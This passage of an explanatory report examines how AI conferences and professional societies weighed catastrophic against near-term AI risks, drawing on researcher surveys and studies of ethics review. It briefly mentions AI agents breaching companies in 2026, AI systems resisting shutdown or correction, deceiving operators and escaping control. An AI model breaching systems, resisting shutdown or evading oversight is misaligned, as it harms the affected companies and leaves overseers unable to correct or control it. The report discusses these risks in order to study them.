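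Older societies have found it hard to agree on any such list. IASEAI found this easier because people who join an association for safe AI mostly share its purpose, which is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". That is a very strict requirement, since developers can't yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave.

The same agreement makes IASEAI's statements less informative to outsiders. A warning of extinction from AAAI, which has many sceptics, would give a minister reason to think that opinion in the field had shifted. A warning from IASEAI would be less surprising. IASEAI also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on one side of the debate. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million for general support. The grant doesn't mean that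 the institute decides what IASEAI says, but critics will bring it up.

### The debates of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow such research deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

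In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. In September ABC News (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Later that month world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. That autumn OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed its next model.

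News searches for AAAI, ACM, BCS and IEEE turn up no statement from any of them on the training pauses, the American tests or the proposed limits on superintelligence. This is fairly weak evidence that they said nothing, because a society can post a statement on its own website without getting news coverage. But if any of the four did take a position, it did not become a prominent part of the debate. The searches did not cover the boards of NeurIPS and ICML or societies outside the United States and Britain, so those bodies may have made statements.

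### Should societies stay neutral?

The best argument for neutrality is that members disagree. A society collects dues from people who think AI could kill everyone and from people who think this is nonsense, and it has no obvious right to speak for one group against the other. If it endorsed a ban on superintelligence by a narrow vote, many of the members who opposed the ban might leave. Its advice might also carry less weight on subjects where members agree, such as the failings of software that detects AI-written text.

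A society whose members disagree can still report the range of their views. Suppose AAAI asked a random sample of members for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer might be 3%, with a quarter of answers below 0.1% and a quarter above 15%. AAAI could publish those figures without endorsing any of them, and a government would learn more from them than from a letter that avoids the subject. The 2025 survey came close to this but reported no figure for extinction.

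Charitable status is a weaker argument. US tax law limits how much AAAI can lobby, but defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation. A comment to a government agency about its safety tests would not count, nor would an opinion on a company's decision to pause its own training. BCS is also a charity, under British law, and publicly opposed a pause.

Another argument against taking official positions is that computer scientists have a poor record of forecasting their own field. A society that had made the 2008–09 panel's reassurance its official policy would have found it embarrassing to withdraw. But this argument applies to confident denials as much as to confident warnings. BCS was making a forecast when it declared that AI was not an existential threat, and it had no more expertise in forecasting than the people it was answering.

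Many useful questions don't require a forecast. ACM's members could assess whether the American hacking tests measure what they are supposed to, and IEEE's could write a standard for checking that a company has paused its training. The pause letter called for shared safety protocols and independent audits, which are close to work IEEE already does.

When professional societies stay silent, they also leave the discussion to others. Most of the prominent participants in 2026 were company heads, their employees, politicians and campaigners. The company heads understood the technology but had a great deal of money at stake. A society like AAAI has many academics, who generally have less to lose from an unwelcome answer.

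The superintelligence statement makes the societies' silence more awkward. Its signatories want a prohibition to stay in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety. In a poll the Future of Life Institute released alongside the statement, 64% of Americans wanted scientific agreement before anyone developed superintelligence. The institute was campaigning for that answer, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Neither the statement nor the poll specifies who would determine whether scientists agreed. AAAI, ACM and IEEE are obvious candidates, but none of them currently seems to have a procedure for this.

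## How did attention to catastrophic risk compare with attention to near-term harms, and why?

Conferences and professional societies paid more attention to near-term harms than to catastrophic risk. Panels and drafting committees sometimes discussed catastrophic risk at length, but nearly all the enforceable rules addressed near-term harms.

| Episode | Harms named | Own part for catastrophic risk? | Anything binding? |
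|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Loss of control, privacy, criminal misuse, liability | Yes, one of three subgroups | No |
| IEEE guidelines, 2016–19 | Privacy, bias, autonomous weapons, systems that resist correction | In the drafts, but not in the 2019 edition | No |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Privacy, autonomous weapons, self-improving systems, superintelligence | Yes, 5 of 23 principles | No |
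| ACM code of ethics, 2018 | Injury, damage to property and the environment, risks of machine learning | No | Yes, for members |
| AIES, from 2018 | Bias, lost jobs, control of AI | Among the first year's topics, but few papers | No |
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | Authors' choice, often bias and privacy | No | Yes, for one year |
| NeurIPS ethics review, from 2020 | Missing consent, discrimination, misuse, environmental damage | No | Yes, chairs can reject papers |
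| ACM policy principles, 2017–23 | Bias, disinformation, an unexplained "catastrophic harm" | No | No |
| AAAI presidents' letter, from 2022 or later | Errors, bias, privacy, misuse, jobs | No | No |
| BCS open letter, 2023 | Existential threat, which BCS denied | Only the denial | No |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Misinformation, cybercrime, autonomous weapons, loss of control | Shared a chapter with ethics | No |

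No episode had both a separate part on catastrophic risk and a binding rule, though ACM's code and NeurIPS's ethics rules are broad enough to cover some catastrophes.

### Four questions behind two labels

Some of these harms are hard to sort. Autonomous weapons already exist, for example, but they could one day kill on an enormous scale. At the 2020 AIES conference, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions, each of which is a matter of degree:

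- Capabilities: does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced systems? An AI system that repeatedly redesigns itself is towards the advanced end.
- Impacts: do the effects come soon or far in the future? Today's hiring software could entrench inequality for generations, so a current system can have distant effects.
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? Leaks of personal data are familiar and well understood.
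- Extremity: how large is the harm? An engineered pandemic would be extreme.

Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers who thought in terms of two camps would neglect whatever fell between them, including the long-term effects of current systems. They also thought the labels led people to argue past each other. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who served on both AAAI panels, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument for the threat did not depend on superintelligence being close. The underlying disagreement was whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, another member of the first AAAI panel, thought they could not, and compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

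The four questions also help explain the table. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, so binding rules can cover extreme harms. The dangers that no binding rule covers mostly involve future systems and a lot of uncertainty.

### A habit of avoiding predictions

Conitzer and Russell's explanation, in AAAI's 2025 report, was that researchers stopped speculating about the future after broken promises had embarrassed the field. This fits the first AAAI panel's irritation with futurists and the reaction of Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam. He regretted taking part in a 2023 survey about the future of AI and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* of "baseless speculation about human extinction".

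But most people who began that survey were willing to speculate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and the questions about extinction put off very few of them. Researchers who dislike forecasting may have ignored the invitation, as 85% of recipients did. Still, thousands privately estimated the probability of extinction, so reluctance to speculate probably affects what researchers say in public more than what they think.

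The habit was also selective. The first AAAI panel and BCS both made forecasts about catastrophe, and both forecasts were reassuring.

### One paper at a time

Conferences judge papers one at a time, which makes catastrophic risk hard to catch because it builds up across many papers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers who work independently and do nothing reckless could together create a serious danger if somebody carelessly combined their results. Someone reviewing just one of their papers would have no reason to object to it.

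This explains much of NeurIPS's approach, but not all of it. Carbon emissions also build up across many papers, each of which adds almost nothing to climate change, yet NeurIPS lists environmental impact as an ethical concern. ACM's code of ethics and policy statements do not involve assessing papers, but they also left out loss of control.

### Harms that people can document

An author can measure the electricity a training run used, and a reviewer can check whether a dataset's creators withdrew it, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a paper adds to the chance of losing control of AI.

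Even specialists find the less familiar risks hard to judge. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to estimate the harm from 24 risks. The specialists disagreed particularly about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which, unlike cybercrime, have no historical record to base an estimate on.

Sceptics treat the lack of past AI catastrophes as evidence of safety. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment should make people more doubtful that a catastrophe is near. Most of those years are weak evidence, however, because no program from 1975 could have improved itself or deceived its operators. The argument was also soon outdated, because by late 2026 rogue AI agents had breached companies and AI had begun to speed up its own development.

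If a lack of evidence held the professional societies back, these events should have prompted them to speak. They don't seem to have done so prominently, although a few months is a short time for a large society to agree on a statement.

### Members and money

Conferences and professional societies often gave catastrophic risk a dedicated place in their work when people already worried about it were involved. The Future of Life Institute hosted the 2017 Asilomar conference and helped sponsor the first AIES, and one of its staff co-chaired IEEE's committee on superintelligence. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 is an exception, since it gave the subject a subgroup without inviting the people best known for worrying about it.

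Researchers' views on catastrophic risk seem to depend more on their specialty than on whether they work in academia or industry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether catastrophic risks were "generally overstated", on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. Although the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, the gap is very large.

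Company money could still have influenced the rules. More than half of the NeurIPS board works for companies, some of which would lose a great deal if conferences restricted research that makes AI more capable. There is no direct evidence that they blocked such a rule. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, though signing it required much less of them than accepting limits on research would.

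### Did researchers simply think the risk was low?

The results of the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%.

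| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | 20%, where known | Chance of each level of harm by 2030, for 24 risks | At least 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 risks |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | 10% | Agreement that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
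| O’Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 researchers | 4.3% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3%, alignment and control 4% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 15% | Chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |

The 3% and 5% figures are compatible. A researcher could give the median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but a question about people's single greatest worry doesn't measure how seriously they take other risks.

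Their reported response rate of 7.6% also needs care because it counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4.3% of the people they invited, after leaving out unfinished surveys and those without a completed consent form.

Critics objected that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and pointed out that its organisers focus on existential risk. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answered that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk estimate of 5%. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result. But it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question, so the 5% is better evidence of researchers' attitudes than of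 the actual risk. AI Impacts' 2024 rerun, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, drew 1,580 respondents.

The specialists' figures from 2025 look much more alarming, partly because Saeri and colleagues used a lower threshold for catastrophe: more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The specialists also rated only risks in their own areas, where they may be especially worried. Over three rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. They evidently thought that some familiar near-term harms could become catastrophes too.

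Sincere doubt is common, though. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about" and 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Some of this doubt may be poorly informed. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the warning that AI systems would resist being switched off. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about such ideas, but that may be because people seldom read about dangers they don't believe in.

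These divisions help explain why the societies have mostly avoided discussing extinction. Doubt about catastrophic risks does less to explain the conference rules, since about three-quarters of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about those risks and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

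Many critics think the risk of extinction from AI already gets too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the critics' argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms.

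They found the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, so their reasons deserve more weight than their conclusion.

On hype, they noted that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year, but thought ChatGPT explained both the funding and the worry. That is plausible. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has argued that companies made the promise that AGI will transform society central to their pitch to investors. However, that promise is different from a warning that AGI might kill everyone, even if the same people sometimes make both.

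Responding to the point about executives, they said that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, but usually by playing down the risks, whereas warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulation.

Their evidence about companies was weak. They cited Google's decision to take an image generator offline in 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company could do either and still prefer to talk about the distant future.

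California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also argued that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another, though they accepted that there might be some trade-offs. Conferences face more of these trade-offs than legislatures do, because papers have page limits and reviewers have limited time. It is therefore more plausible that catastrophic risk would distract from near-term harms at NeurIPS than in California's legislature. But there is little sign that this has happened at NeurIPS or AIES, since near-term harms dominate NeurIPS's rules and the titles of AIES papers.

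Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

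In one of the three experiments, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the next experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. A funder with a fixed budget might well move money from research on bias to research on extinction, even if nobody there cared any less about bias.

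### Do ethics procedures crowd out catastrophic risk?

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, makes the opposite complaint, objecting to critics who want to set aside existential risk in favour of immediate harms. One could argue similarly about conferences, that researchers have limited time and patience for thinking about harm, that ethics procedures use up both on near-term problems, and that some of this effort would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk.

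Authors complained about the 2020 impact statements, and after answering 16 checklist questions they are unlikely to welcome a separate form on extinction risk. But ethics review is only a small part of a conference's work, since most papers never reach an ethics reviewer.

The effort spent on impact statements and ethics review probably would not otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk. NeurIPS had neither before 2020, and nothing suggests that authors used the extra time to write about loss of control. Ethics reviewers who know about consent and crowdworkers' pay also couldn't easily judge whether an AI agent might escape its operators' control.

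Work on present harms may reduce catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, AI-written falsehoods about a vaccine could make a severe pandemic much deadlier.

The complaint is stronger as a claim about what people notice. Reviewers learn what an ethical problem looks like from a list of eight ethical concerns, and they may assume that a paper is safe if they tick none of the boxes. NeurIPS could partly fix this by adding loss of control to the list while keeping privacy and bias.

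### The case against AGI as a goal

In 2025 ICML published a position paper that challenged what the field was trying to build. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, identified six "traps" that they thought talk of AGI made worse:

- People use the term as if they agreed on what it meant.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that nobody can refute.
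- Definitions of intelligence hide political and ethical choices.
- Money and luck decide which goals researchers pursue.
- The word "general" lets developers put off deciding what a system is for.
- Other disciplines and the communities that AI affects have little say.

They cited a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Publicly, OpenAI defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

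Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted the field to have many specific goals instead of the single goal of AGI, and to let more people help choose them. They admitted that a better definition of AGI might solve these problems. But they thought that any single goal would discourage variety, and that the term had become so loaded that people could use utopian or dystopian visions of AGI to demand power and resources.

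Someone who fears losing control of AI could accept much of this, since a field that built specialised tools would be less likely to create something nobody could stop. But companies can pursue AGI whether or not ICML's authors approve, and vague definitions don't make their systems less capable. If academics avoided the subject because the term was vague, they would leave it to companies with products to sell. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted researchers to help the public distinguish hype from reality, which would require some researchers to keep studying what companies build in the name of AGI.

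## Have these measures changed how researchers work?

These measures have changed some projects, but more often researchers have changed only what they wrote. In a large study of ethics flags, about one in six resubmitted papers had new methods or procedures that addressed the reviewer's concern. An experiment with ACM's code of ethics found no effect on people's decisions. The most encouraging results come from a Stanford University programme that reviews projects before they receive grants, though this evidence is mainly researchers' own reports.

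A measure has a real effect when someone acts differently because of it, such as by dropping a project or keeping private a model they would otherwise have released. If a team adds a warning that its voice-cloning model could help fraudsters but still puts the model online, the risk remains the same. The warning might help a bank prepare for such fraud, though only if someone there reads the paper.

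### An experiment with ACM's code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each of 11 dilemmas about ordinary software work, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

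The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't.

This is decent evidence that showing people the code once does not have a large effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a question that divided people evenly. If the code changed one decision in ten, the researchers would probably have missed it, even though that would add up to many decisions across a whole profession.

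The control group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It measured what people said they would do, without pressure from a manager or deadline. Because it tested a single reading of the code, it couldn't detect later effects, such as an engineer who might cite the code years later when refusing an order. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

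They also noticed that 19 students recognised the Volkswagen story, and that none of them would have written the cheating software. They suggested that developers might learn more from well-known scandals than from principles. That is plausible, although students who follow such news may already be more conscientious. Catastrophic risk would also be harder to teach this way, because there are no past cases of human extinction to study.

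According to NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill still thought it admirable that ACM maintains a code of ethics, but wanted to know what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

### What authors write when a conference asks

The published checklists from EMNLP 2025 let outsiders see how much effort authors had made. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists of all 3,214 accepted papers and found that 53% of authors were "dismissing" the potential risks of their work.

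That description is a bit harsh. The main track had 1,809 papers, so 53% is about 960, but Jinnath and Zhao counted only 223 "no" answers to the question about risks. Most of the other authors therefore seem to have answered "not applicable", which may be right for a paper on medieval Icelandic grammar.

Authors who answered "no" to a question were supposed to explain why. About 45% of their explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. A short explanation can be complete, such as "We release no data or models," but 17% of the explanations about risks were blank. Some authors who answered "yes" referred readers to a section that discussed only technical limitations.

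*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looked at two conferences. ISMIR offered authors an optional extra page on ethics in 2024. Of the 133 papers, 37 used it, and 29 of those discussed ethical implications. NIME requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 recent papers on AI had one. Most of these statements were a single paragraph that closely followed the official instructions, which ask about funding, conflicts of interest and consent. A conference that wants authors to think about loss of control over AI would therefore probably have to mention it by name.

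Authors who use ICML's stock text don't have to write anything of their own. But *Tool-Genesis* (2026) contains a conference template with the same text and a warning that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. The warning gives authors a reason to write more only if they expect a flag.

At NeurIPS in 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tested an AI program that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Volunteers submitted 234 papers. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist. Goldberg and colleagues didn't claim that the program caused any changes, and most of the checklist questions were about good scientific practice.

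They also found that authors could get more lenient assessments from the checking program by having an AI system rewrite their justifications, and that the rewrites could include fabricated claims. A long, thoughtful-looking answer is therefore weaker evidence of thought than it was in 2020, when most authors had to write their own.

### What authors did after an ethics flag

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the research itself. They chose ICLR because it publishes its reviews of rejected papers. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the 47,893 submissions the team collected, and 1,857 of the flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn. The team found later public versions of 446 of these and compared them with the originals.

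In 217 cases (49%), the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), they mainly changed the wording, for example by discussing harms at greater length. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed their methods, procedures or both. Some added safety tests, removed details that identified people, or obtained consent.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. After a rejection, the reviewers no longer had any power over the paper, and the next conference's reviewers might never hear of the problem.

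The true effect of the flags could be smaller than 17%, because some of the 76 teams may have changed their work for other reasons. It could also be larger, because the study could not detect projects that authors abandoned over a flag, which would be the largest effect a flag could have. The study found no later version of about 1,400 flagged papers. Most of their authors may have given up after a rejection or published under a title that the search missed, but it would matter if even a small share gave up because of a flag.

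The study also left out accepted papers, over which a conference has the most power. In 2020 and 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers only on condition that their authors make changes, so it certainly had some direct effect, though on very few papers.

Authors were not always wrong to leave a paper unchanged. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised an ethical concern, and that reviewer may have been mistaken. It would help to know whether authors ignore technical criticism just as often after a rejection, because if they do, the problem is with peer review in general. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared review to a "coin flip".

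Conferences can be much tougher when a violation is easy to prove. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 506 reviewers linked to them broke rules on using language models. The reviewers had explicitly agreed to those rules, so agreement alone was not enough to make them comply. By contrast, the main track of NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021. Organisers can't easily prove that a team thought too little about how others might misuse its work.

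Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reassess the problem. This would make it harder for authors to escape a valid concern by changing conferences. They would also have to answer a mistaken concern twice, although the new reviewer would not have to accept the earlier verdict.

### Review before the grant

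Changing the design of a finished project may mean repeating a year's work, while adding a paragraph takes an hour. If a reviewer raises a concern before the project starts, changing the design takes much less work.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, founded in 2020. Researchers applying for certain AI grants attach a statement that describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to the world, and explains how their design will reduce them. The funder first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two panelists, including someone from outside the project's field, then read each selected proposal and may ask the researchers to respond or revise their plans. The funder releases the money only when this process is complete.

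The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked the teams behind all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond, and eventually supported every project. One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panelists worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, so the team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects that went through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%. All the respondents said they were willing to go through the review again.

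The interviews offer weaker evidence of change. Only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change, though six others were at too early a stage to do so. One engineering team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher thought the panel's advice could have changed their project, but they had already collected the data.

Some commitments were mainly about what researchers would write. A team developing a stress sensor for workplaces promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other engineers, but an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore it.

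The Stanford results are promising, but they don't prove that early review works better. Bernstein and colleagues had no control group and no record of how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and some researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The 58% is hard to compare with the 17% for ethics flags, since the first figure comes from researchers' own accounts and the second from comparing papers.

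Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the grants, reports that the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Loss of control was not among the seven most common risks the institute listed.

One case did involve a potentially catastrophic danger. Researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, but realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel pressed them to do more. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The programme then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A conference reviewer could have raised the same concern, but probably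 only after the algorithm had been built.

The Stanford team does not seem to have published a newer survey of whether projects changed, but the review continues. Applicants for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* must still submit a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendation is one of the criteria for awarding about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each.

In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the founders, said the biggest challenge was scaling up the process. If two panelists had reviewed each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, the conference would have needed over 43,000 reviews. Funders are better placed to run such a process, since they handle fewer projects and can withhold money. But as Prunkl and colleagues point out, funders' criteria mostly concern benefits, so applicants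 have little reason to volunteer harms. Stanford HAI has urged the US National Science Foundation to ask applicants about both.

### Could the main effects be indirect?

Conference rules may matter more for what they teach researchers than for the problem papers they identify. A student who writes an impact statement at 23 may run a laboratory at 35, and the habit of considering a project's impact may change which projects they choose. One medical researcher told the Stanford interviewers that the review had "started that spark" of interest in research ethics.

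Ethics rules have also spread from one conference to another. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022. The same year, a US National Academies report called for conferences and journals to review the ethics of research before publication, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024). Professional societies may also have given officials and engineers a common vocabulary. If both already know what an "audit" or "data provenance" involves, regulators can write clearer rules and companies have less excuse for misunderstanding them.

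This is a reasonable case, but the spread of rules doesn't show that they work, since one conference can copy another's mistake. If a new norm had taken hold, authors would also discuss harms without being told to, but only about a third of NeurIPS papers did so after the separate statement became optional. Barnett and colleagues cite a review of research on AI-generated audio in which fewer than 10% of papers discussed any negative impact.

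Some companies set up ethics reviews before the NeurIPS rule of 2020, so the rule can't have caused them. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) notes that Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019. Companies and conferences may all have been responding to the same public criticism of AI.

Researchers could test the indirect effects. Conferences adopted their rules in different years, so someone could compare the later projects of authors who first published under a rule with those of similar authors who didn't. A conference could also offer ethics training to a random half of its new authors and check five years later what they had built and released. A historian could study the effect on regulators by tracing the wording of AI laws to its sources and asking the drafters what they had read. Each study should count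 decisions, such as a team's decision to delay a release, because counting mentions of ethics wouldn't show whether researchers had changed how they work.

### Research that conferences never see

Even an effective conference rule would reach only people who submit papers, though companies still submit many. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 1,425 papers from industry and 4,851 from universities on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Google and Microsoft each produced more than any university.

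But companies' presence at leading AI conferences seems to be shrinking. The share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which suggests that large companies may increasingly be publishing through their own channels. The fall is modest, and industry funding is only a rough measure of frontier research, since companies can also fund small university projects.

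Neither figure measures how much frontier work escapes review. A company could publish a hundred papers on minor experiments and nothing about how it trained its most powerful model, and outsiders can't count the experiments it keeps secret. The work companies publish is very influential. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each collected far more citations for research on AI safety and reliability than any leading university it examined. Other researchers will read the results these companies release on their own websites whether or not an ethics reviewer has seen them.
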